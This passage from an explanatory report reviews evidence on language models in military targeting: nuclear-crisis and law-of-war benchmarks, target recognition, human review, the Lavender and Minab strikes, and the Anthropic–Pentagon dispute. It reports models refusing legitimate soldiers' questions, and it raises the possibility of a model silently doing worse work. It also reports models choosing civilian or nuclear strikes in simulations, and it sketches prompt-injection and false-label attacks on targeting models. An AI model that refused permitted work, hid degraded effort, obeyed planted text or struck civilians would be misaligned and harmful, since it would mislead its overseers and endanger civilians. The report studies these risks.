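Touchent deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt and presented the decision as a move in an academic game, partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The high launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real war. The difference between languages is more worrying for military users, because coalition officers who use different languages could get different advice from the same model.

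Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, far below the rates in Payne's games. One likely reason is that Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models played through whole crises in which each move provoked the next.

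All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder response in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options and used a setting that allows answers to vary, so a military user could probably get more consistent answers. But consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

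These experiments are most relevant to software that helps commanders plan a war. They show that a deadline or a change of language can alter a model's advice, which is a good reason to test orders in many wordings. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a drone that must tell a ferry from an attack boat, because the models received written descriptions rather than sensor data, and the questions had no correct answers from which to calculate an error rate. The fixed options also distort the results somewhat. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

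### The finding of 16.7 to 66.7 per cent

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that language models broke the law of war in 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of military simulations. These percentages count whole simulations, not individual decisions.

Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 30 simulations each. In every simulation, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, a nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals. Drinkall counted a breach if any nation struck a civilian target. This happened in 16.7 per cent of the simulations with Gemini, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent of those with Llama.

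Six nations could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, so a simulation had at most 252 actions. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum, and Gemini averaged 0.9, or about 0.4 per cent. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because nations did not have to use all three actions. Even a small rate per action can make a breach likely over a long simulation. If each of the 252 actions had an independent 0.44 per cent chance of being a civilian strike, about two-thirds of simulations would contain at least one.

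Even the lower percentages are serious, because the models had not mistaken a civilian target for a military one. The list named the refugee camp and warned that striking it would cause extensive civilian harm, and the prompt told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. Civilian strikes also became more common as the war went on. An average of 2.5 per cent of simulations included one on each of the first four turns, compared with 25.3 per cent on each of the last five, so a short test would have missed most of them.

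Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The study is good evidence that those models would sometimes propose plainly unlawful attacks in a long simulated war, but it does not measure how often a current model would get real targeting decisions wrong.

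### Knowing the law and applying it

Models do well when a question points them to the relevant rule. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent. The sample questions had three options each, so guessing would have scored about 33 per cent on questions like those.

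One question concerned an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. A model had to recognise the rules of proportionality and precaution to answer correctly, but it did not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for that target, which is the harder part of a commander's job.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that judgment in *WARBENCH*. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The scenarios contained legal constraints, such as a protected building near a military target, and the researchers measured how often each model's plans respected them. The rate was 92.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 88.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 85.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For three small models, it was between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent.

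Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Models that mentioned more of the applicable constraints also complied more often, which suggests that many violations occurred because the model had not identified the rule that applied. This may explain why scores were higher in the test by Johns and colleagues, where the question pointed to the rule, although the two tests mostly used different models.

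The results for small models matter most for drones. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per parameter to four, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The compressed model still took about 17 seconds per decision on a powerful gaming laptop, long enough for a boat doing 35 knots to travel about 300 metres.

These results call for caution, partly because the small models were general-purpose and a drone maker would probably train its model for a narrower task than planning a battle. Li and colleagues also used three of the nine tested models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which finished first and second. The judges followed checklists written by three military lawyers, but a difference of a few points between the leading models may still reflect a judge's preference for its own answers. The gap between 92 and 31 per cent is too large to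 explain that way.

### Recognising targets

Extra training can make a model accurate at a narrow task. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a model that accepts images and text to answer questions about military vehicles in radar images. The model identified fine details of the targets with 98 per cent accuracy, a skill that may take human analysts months of training and years of practice to master. However, Ramirez describes the benchmark, which draws on a single public dataset, as a work in progress.

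An accuracy of 98 per cent may be excellent for an analyst's assistant but far too low for a weapon. Suppose a model identifies attacking boats with that accuracy, and five of the 1,000 boats that pass through a harbour in a week are attackers. The model will probably flag all five, but it will also flag about 20 of the 995 innocent boats, so four out of five alarms will be false. An analyst can recheck the 25 flagged boats, but a drone that attacks every boat the model flags will mostly attack innocent people.

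### Refusing legitimate orders

A model can also fail by refusing to help. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions, written by US Army veterans, that soldiers might realistically ask. The highest refusal rate was 98.2 per cent. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1 per cent and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent.

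These rates do not apply to ordinary military work, because the veterans picked questions that a model was likely to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military language models and has an interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. They tested public versions of the models, and the versions on classified networks may refuse less. Refusals were rare in the test by Johns and colleagues, which avoided violent wording.

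A model's refusals are also poor evidence that it can judge what is lawful. The commercial models that Li and colleagues tested refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. Emil Michael's fear that a model might refuse a lawful request during an operation is therefore reasonable.

When a model openly refuses a task, the user at least knows to find another way. If it did worse work without saying so, the user might not notice.

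### Hostile text and images

An enemy will try to make the model fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that adversaries could corrupt a model's training data or design inputs to mislead it. Language models are especially vulnerable because they receive both instructions and information as text. A model summarising documents from a captured computer could come across a sentence telling it to leave a certain depot off the target list. A human reader would find the sentence odd, but the model might follow it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

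Images can carry misleading text too. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's image model, trained on pictures and captions, classified the apple as an iPod. Newer models may be harder to fool this way. In the harbour, an enemy could try painting the name of a rescue service on an attack boat. Human crews also face false markings, but an enemy can test thousands of designs on a publicly available model before painting one.

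No known published test has measured how often such tricks work on a language model that selects or ranks military targets. The closest evidence here comes from Jensen and colleagues, who added sentences saying that a country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or strikes significantly more often, by up to 8.3 percentage points. The sentences were part of the experiment and not an enemy's deception, so the result shows only that a little added text can shift some models' advice.

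### Why testing is hard

Suppose testers want to cover 20 ways of wording an order, 50 types of boat, ten combinations of light and weather, and 20 backgrounds. That makes 200,000 combinations, not counting any enemy attempts at deception. They can try only a sample of these, and the officer may use a wording that isn't among the 20. Testers also need to run each case more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

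Real conditions may differ from those in the training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. The model can be wrong without warning, since it may report the same confidence in an unfamiliar place as in a familiar one. Li and colleagues found that even the strongest models planned worse in difficult terrain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, where civilians are more likely to be nearby.

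Updates are another problem because testers have to repeat the important tests for each new version. Hegseth's January memorandum calls for new models to reach the forces within 30 days, which may be enough time for simulator tests but not for a large number of test flights.

The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures must be. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives approximately 3/*n*. They call this the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures in *n* trials.

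The table applies this rule to about 13,000 targets, the number US forces reportedly hit in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors this rate would cause in 13,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 | About 1 |

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. A simulator that needs 30 seconds per trial could complete 30,000 in about ten days, but a team that flew 20 real tests a day would need more than four years.

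By the same arithmetic, a small sample with no failures proves little. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet never launched in 30 Japanese runs, which is compatible with a true launch rate of almost 10 per cent. Claude played 14 of Payne's games and never reached all-out nuclear war, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 19 per cent.

Independence between trials is the hardest condition to meet. If testers run 300 trials in each of 100 harbours, they have 30,000 trials. But if the model tends to fail because of a feature of a particular harbour, such as an unusual type of local ferry, they have only 100 independent cases. The upper bound on the share of harbours where it fails is then about 3 per cent.

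### Better models, narrower tasks and human error

The case for using language models has grown stronger as the models have improved. The leading models in the test by Li and colleagues respected most of the legal constraints, and developers have released more capable ones since. Li and colleagues also found that models were less likely to commit violations when they reasoned at length before answering. However, newer models do not always score higher. In the test by Johns and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1 per cent, slightly below the 93.3 per cent of the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

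A narrow task also requires less of the model. If a language model only turns the harbour officer's words into a search plan, and separate software keeps the weapon locked, a misunderstanding may waste an hour without killing anyone. Ordinary code could have blocked every strike on a civilian target in Drinkall's simulations, because the action list labelled those targets as civilian.

Independent checks can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test a system. Suppose a model proposes a forbidden target once in 100 orders, and a separate check misses one in 100 of those proposals. Together they let through one forbidden attack in 10,000 orders. Testers could support each of the two rates with about 300 trials without a failure, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 30,000. This works only if the model and the check fail for different reasons. If both rely on the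 same outdated map, the check will miss far more than one in 100 of the model's mistakes.

Some rules are also hard to write as code. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines checks for rules that depend on location, earlier events and the meaning of a text all at once. In the harbour, for example, a commander might forbid attacks within 500 metres of the ferry terminal once passengers start boarding. A checker can measure the distance, but it also needs a reliable way to detect from radio messages or video that boarding has started. If a language model supplies that information, the check again depends on one.

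The strongest reply to the developers is that people make mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. If a model would make fewer such errors than a tired crew, keeping it out of the weapon could lead to more deaths. A rule that software must never fail would be unreasonable, since no crew could meet it.

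Nobody can tell from the published results whether a current language model would make more mistakes than a trained crew in choosing which boat to attack. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues collected human answers to compare with those of the models. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but in a political crisis, not in identifying targets.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. A thousand drones with the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand crews will make different ones. Engineers can correct the drones' mistake with one update, which is much faster than retraining a thousand crews. But the update would need testing, and the drones may have attacked many boats before anyone noticed the problem.

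Amodei's position is therefore reasonable for a weapon in which a language model selects targets without an independent check. The tested models were too easily swayed by irrelevant details and missed too many legal constraints to be assumed safe in that role. The evidence against narrower uses is much weaker, particularly when a failure leaves the weapon locked.

### Tests that would settle the matter

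A useful test would cover the complete weapon, including its sensors, its rule checks and the exact version of the model. Testers would give the same recorded situations to that weapon, to trained crews and to a weapon with a conventional classifier. They would include the classifier because a language model that outperforms the crews may still be a worse choice than simpler software. Before the test, officials would have to decide which errors count and how many they would accept, and they would have to count attacks on civilians separately from missed targets.

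The test situations should come from places the developers have never seen, and the developers should not receive them in advance. Some would involve jammed links, missing reports or misheard orders. A separate team would play the enemy and try to fool the weapon with decoys, false markings and planted text. That team would need time to learn from its failures, as a real enemy would.

Comparing a model with people takes fewer trials than proving that failures are extremely rare. If crews chose the wrong target in 1 per cent of cases and the weapon did so in 0.5 per cent, testers would need about 4,700 independent cases for the crews and as many for the weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They could run most of these in a simulator and repeat a smaller number with real drones to check that the simulator is realistic.

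If the weapon made fewer serious errors than the crews, including when the enemy team attacked, the reliability objection would no longer hold for that version, task and type of place. If it did worse, or failed whenever the harbour was unfamiliar, Amodei would have the evidence about weapons that is now missing. The armed forces might have to keep the individual cases secret, but independent testers with security clearances could publish the number of trials and errors.

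## Whether human approval amounts to control

The Pentagon, the developers and the supporters of a treaty all promise or demand that a human be involved in the use of force. An officer who studies one target for an hour and one who presses "approve" three times a minute both provide human approval, but the second has little chance of stopping a bad strike.

### What an officer needs in order to refuse

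Suppose a language model has labelled a depot a "probable resupply point", and an officer must decide whether to approve an attack. The officer needs information from outside that system, such as a fresh drone image or a call to someone who knows the town. With only the model's summary, the officer can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. The officer also needs time to look, and must know what a resupply point looks like from above and which mistakes the software tends to make.

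An officer who spots an error needs the authority to act on it. If superiors count approvals per shift, or ask for an explanation only when someone refuses, the officer has little real authority to refuse. The situation can also change after approval. If a bus full of evacuees pulls into the depot while the drone is on its way, someone has to be able to call off the attack.

An officer needs both time and good information to judge a target. An hour of study achieves little if every document repeats the same mistake, and an excellent second source is no use if the officer has only ten seconds to read it. In a letter to Congress published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition asks that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

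### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants could change their first answer after seeing a suggestion attributed to an AI or to a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse by reducing their suspicion before they have learned where the software fails.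 People's answers were also affected by harder tasks and by descriptions of the adviser as highly competent. But this was a survey, so it did not test people who were tired, under fire or had already judged hundreds of aircraft that day.

Soldiers may judge AI better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. It describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This is encouraging for the Pentagon, which can train its reviewers. However, the paper also warns that senior officials can adopt or organise a decision-support system badly even if each operator uses it sensibly.

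Doctors are a useful comparison because they also make life-and-death decisions from incomplete information. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those who received sound advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial was small, but it suggests that training and the freedom to disagree do not fully protect professionals from a language model's mistakes.

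### What fluent reasons do to a reviewer

An image classifier gives a reviewer a box and a score, such as "truck, 0.71". A language model can add an argument, such as that trucks visited the depot on nine nights and an intercepted message mentions a delivery. The reviewer confirms both statements and feels that the check is complete. But the trucks may have been delivering flour. The error would then be in the step from the evidence to the conclusion, which good prose makes easy to miss.

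In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues found in the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

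A reviewer also cannot assume that the written reasons describe how the model arrived at its proposal. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any target, including one it ranked highly because of a quirk in the wording of the request. Links to the original image and message therefore help the reviewer more than a better-written justification would.

These experiments used medical cases and general knowledge questions. No known published experiment has asked military reviewers to judge proposed targets accompanied by reasons that a language model wrote.

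### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 90 per cent of them are correct. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4.8 minutes per target and 100 errors to catch. If the software proposes 5,000 targets a day with the same accuracy, the time falls to about 58 seconds per target and the number of errors rises to 500. The next table shows how many errors get through.

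| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors approved out of 1,000 proposals | Errors approved out of 5,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 50 |
| 70 per cent | 30 | 150 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 250 |
| 35 per cent | 65 | 325 |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 450 |

Reviewers with less time will probably catch a smaller share of the errors, so reading across a row, which assumes a constant share, is optimistic. If they catch 90 per cent of the errors with 4.8 minutes per proposal but only half with 58 seconds, five times as many proposals lead to 25 times as many wrong approvals, 250 instead of 10.

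The lower rows are plausible. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simple flight simulator with a computer that occasionally gave them wrong instructions. They followed those instructions about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments showed the computer was wrong. The starting figure of 90 per cent may also be too high. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

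Better software would help more than most improvements in review. If 99 per cent of the 1,000 proposals were correct, reviewers who approved everything would let through ten errors. Reviewers of the weaker software would have to catch nine errors in ten to do as well. But with the better software, each reviewer would see only about one error a day among 99 sound proposals, and people find it hard to stay alert for something so rare.

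More reviewers would help too. An army would need 63 reviewers to give each of 1,000 proposals half an hour, and 313 for 5,000 proposals. An army that adopts targeting software partly to save staff would have to reassign some of the staff it saved to review proposals.

### Lavender

The best-known report of very short reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham described in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 software called Lavender, which the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. Lavender was not a language model. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Responsible Statecraft,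 which retells the account, calls this rubber-stamping.

Ten reviewers could check 37,000 names in less than three working days at 20 seconds per name, but would need 37 working days at 4.8 minutes per name. The content of the check matters as much as its length. Confirming that a target is male catches the error if the software has marked a woman, but would never catch it if the software has marked a male civil defence worker who shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to a militant.

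The Israeli army denied the report, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure for more targets, spend 20 seconds on it. The published evidence for the short reviews comes mainly from anonymous officers who spoke to journalists, and no public inquiry has tested it against the army's records. If the officers were right, it is hard to see how those reviews met the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argues that a 20-second assessment leaves out any foreseeable change in the circumstances of the attack.

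### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher.

The school had once been part of a naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2015 and that it had its own entrances soon afterwards, according to the Washington Post's analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

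A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the United States was at fault, probably because of outdated data. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress said that a general from outside Central Command had submitted a first version of the full findings in April and that the command had held on to it since, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor set a date.

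The UN mission's report, dated 14 September, is the most detailed public finding. *UN Report* (2026), by Kyle Anzalone, says the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base next door had strayed, and concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building. The operators could have done so without anyone knowing it was a school, because the database still listed it as a military site. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but news reports differ on which one. Anzalone and Shalev quote a passage about an indiscriminate attack, while other coverage quotes one about making a civilian object the target.

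AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had taken in the outdated record and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had suffered cuts, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he personally believed a human had made the final decision.

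Other sources blame people. Officials told the New York Times that bombing the school was ultimately "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target, according to Futurism. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite images with earlier ones. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, considers the Minab strike another preventable tragedy "with an AI twist" and groups it with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

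Taken together, these accounts indicate that the original error was almost certainly human and years old. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then passed the error on in a recommendation, which people approved without noticing the mistake. No published account traces this target to Claude or any other language model. The strike is still strong evidence about human approval, because a person apparently did approve it. The reviewers seem to have lacked a source that did not depend on the old record. A few more minutes with the same database entry would not have prevented the strike on the school, but a recent photograph of its playground might have.

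### The September 2026 hearing

Minab was part of the context when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on 16 September. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller research centres. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they told members that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the papers that members entered in the record, including Abraham's article on Lavender.

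The commission cannot write laws, and its hearing did not measure how fast reviewers work. Two of the witnesses represented organisations that already campaign on the issue. But the witnesses' concern is consistent with the arithmetic, and the Pentagon has published no data that would address it, such as the median time an officer spends on a Maven recommendation or the share that officers reject. If officers rejected almost none, either the software would have to be extremely accurate or the review would be weak.

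### Remedies for weak review

The simplest remedy is to limit how quickly reviewers can approve targets. If every proposal required half an hour of review, ten reviewers could approve at most 160 a day, and a commander who wanted more would have to find more reviewers. This would have been feasible in Iran, where the war's average of about 340 targets a day would have required 22 reviewers. A limit suits planned strikes on buildings but not strikes on a missile launcher that drives away after ten minutes, so any rule would need an exception, which commanders would be tempted to use often.

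Independent confirmation would have done more in Minab. A rule could require a second source that does not draw on the target database, such as an image from the past month. It could also require two reviewers who do not see each other's answers. If each catches half of the errors and they miss errors independently, about 25 of the 100 errors get through instead of 50. But if both read the same outdated record, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Reviewers could also write down their own judgment before seeing the software's, which makes it harder for a fluent explanation to sway them.

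Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could be an improvement if the software compares new satellite images with old ones and flags changes such as a new wall. But the AI would be a poor substitute for human checking if it consulted the same records as the software that proposed the target.

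A log of each approval would help investigators by showing what the software proposed, which sources the reviewer opened, how long the review took and why the reviewer agreed. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A log would settle that question, and reviewers who know that someone may read it have a reason to look harder. But busy people tend to paste the same reason into every form.

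Planted errors would show whether human review works. Airports already test security staff this way by sometimes projecting a fictitious gun into the scanned image of a passenger's bag. A targeting cell could slip 50 false targets into each day's 1,000 proposals, and checking them would take about four of its 80 reviewing hours. If the reviewers caught 30 of them, their catch rate would be about 60 per cent, give or take 14 points. After ten days at that rate, the margin would shrink to about four points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as a closed base that is now a clinic. Separate software would have to remove every planted target that a reviewer approved before it could reach a weapon.

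Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules are in place. That would remove automation bias from targeting, but not outdated databases. The strikes in Afghanistan that Crootof describes show how badly the older process could fail.

Some members of Congress want to extend the existing rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The revised directive could then cover Maven, which the current one apparently does not. A separate bipartisan bill from July would bar intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful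 human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", as the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes it. On that description, an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds might meet the requirement just by being in the loop.

### Control before the attack

Defenders of autonomous weapons have a good argument that a commander can control attacks without approving each one. A commander who sends drones to hunt fast boats along an empty coast until eight o'clock approves no individual attack, but has had time to think, has checked that the civilian boats are in port and knows roughly what the drones will do. An officer who approves 500 proposed missile targets in a shift may not understand any of them. The commander could well have more control than the officer, even though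 Directive 3000.09 classifies the commander's drones as autonomous and the officer's missiles as semi-autonomous.

Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has more influence in design, programming and authorisation than at the moment of attack. They add that spreading authority across designers, commanders and operators makes it less clear who is accountable for the result. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and found that both affect the human's role in targeting decisions. It would therefore be odd to regulate one strictly and leave the other unregulated.

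Limits set in advance work only while the facts behind them remain true. If a ferry leaves port early, at half past seven, the commander's careful check at six no longer protects it, but an operator watching live video might notice the passengers. Advance limits work best over short periods at sea, in the air or in an empty desert, against targets that do not resemble anything civilian, and they work worst in a city. A commander who had authorised strikes on every naval facility in Minab, after an hour's thought and with a strict time limit, would still have hit the school if the list of facilities came from the same database.

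## Whether a supplier may restrict military use

A supplier can try to secure human control through its contract, rather than relying only on the military's own rules and reviewers. Anthropic tried this, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Of the two federal courts that have since ruled on the government's response, one found that the government had unlawfully punished a critic, and the other found that the Pentagon had acted within its powers.

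### From contract talks to exclusion

The fullest public chronology is in the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 to be allowed all lawful uses of Claude, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March. Lin found these private talks consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

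The dispute became public in January and February, through press reports, an essay by Amodei and an interview with the New York Times. On 24 February Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

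The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the other that it is essential to national security. A defender of Hegseth could reply that depending on a supplier is most dangerous when that supplier is essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing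 advertisements.

Michael afterwards set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides did not reach an agreement. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. Meanwhile, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran.

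### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about foreign components in military computers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces. The secretary can do this only to guard against the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert the system, and must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

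Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford notes that the government has historically applied this law to companies linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she adds that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract or invited new bids.

Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can use a shortened procedure when national security is urgently at stake.

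Under the 2018 act, challenges must be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice, according to the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the section 4713 exclusion in that court, and the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in an ordinary lawsuit in San Francisco.

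### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the measures while the case continued. It restored the situation as it stood on 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. By then more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had asked the company how the measures would affect them. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

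Lin's final ruling of 27 August went against the government on almost every claim. On the free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements, not merely that it could have.

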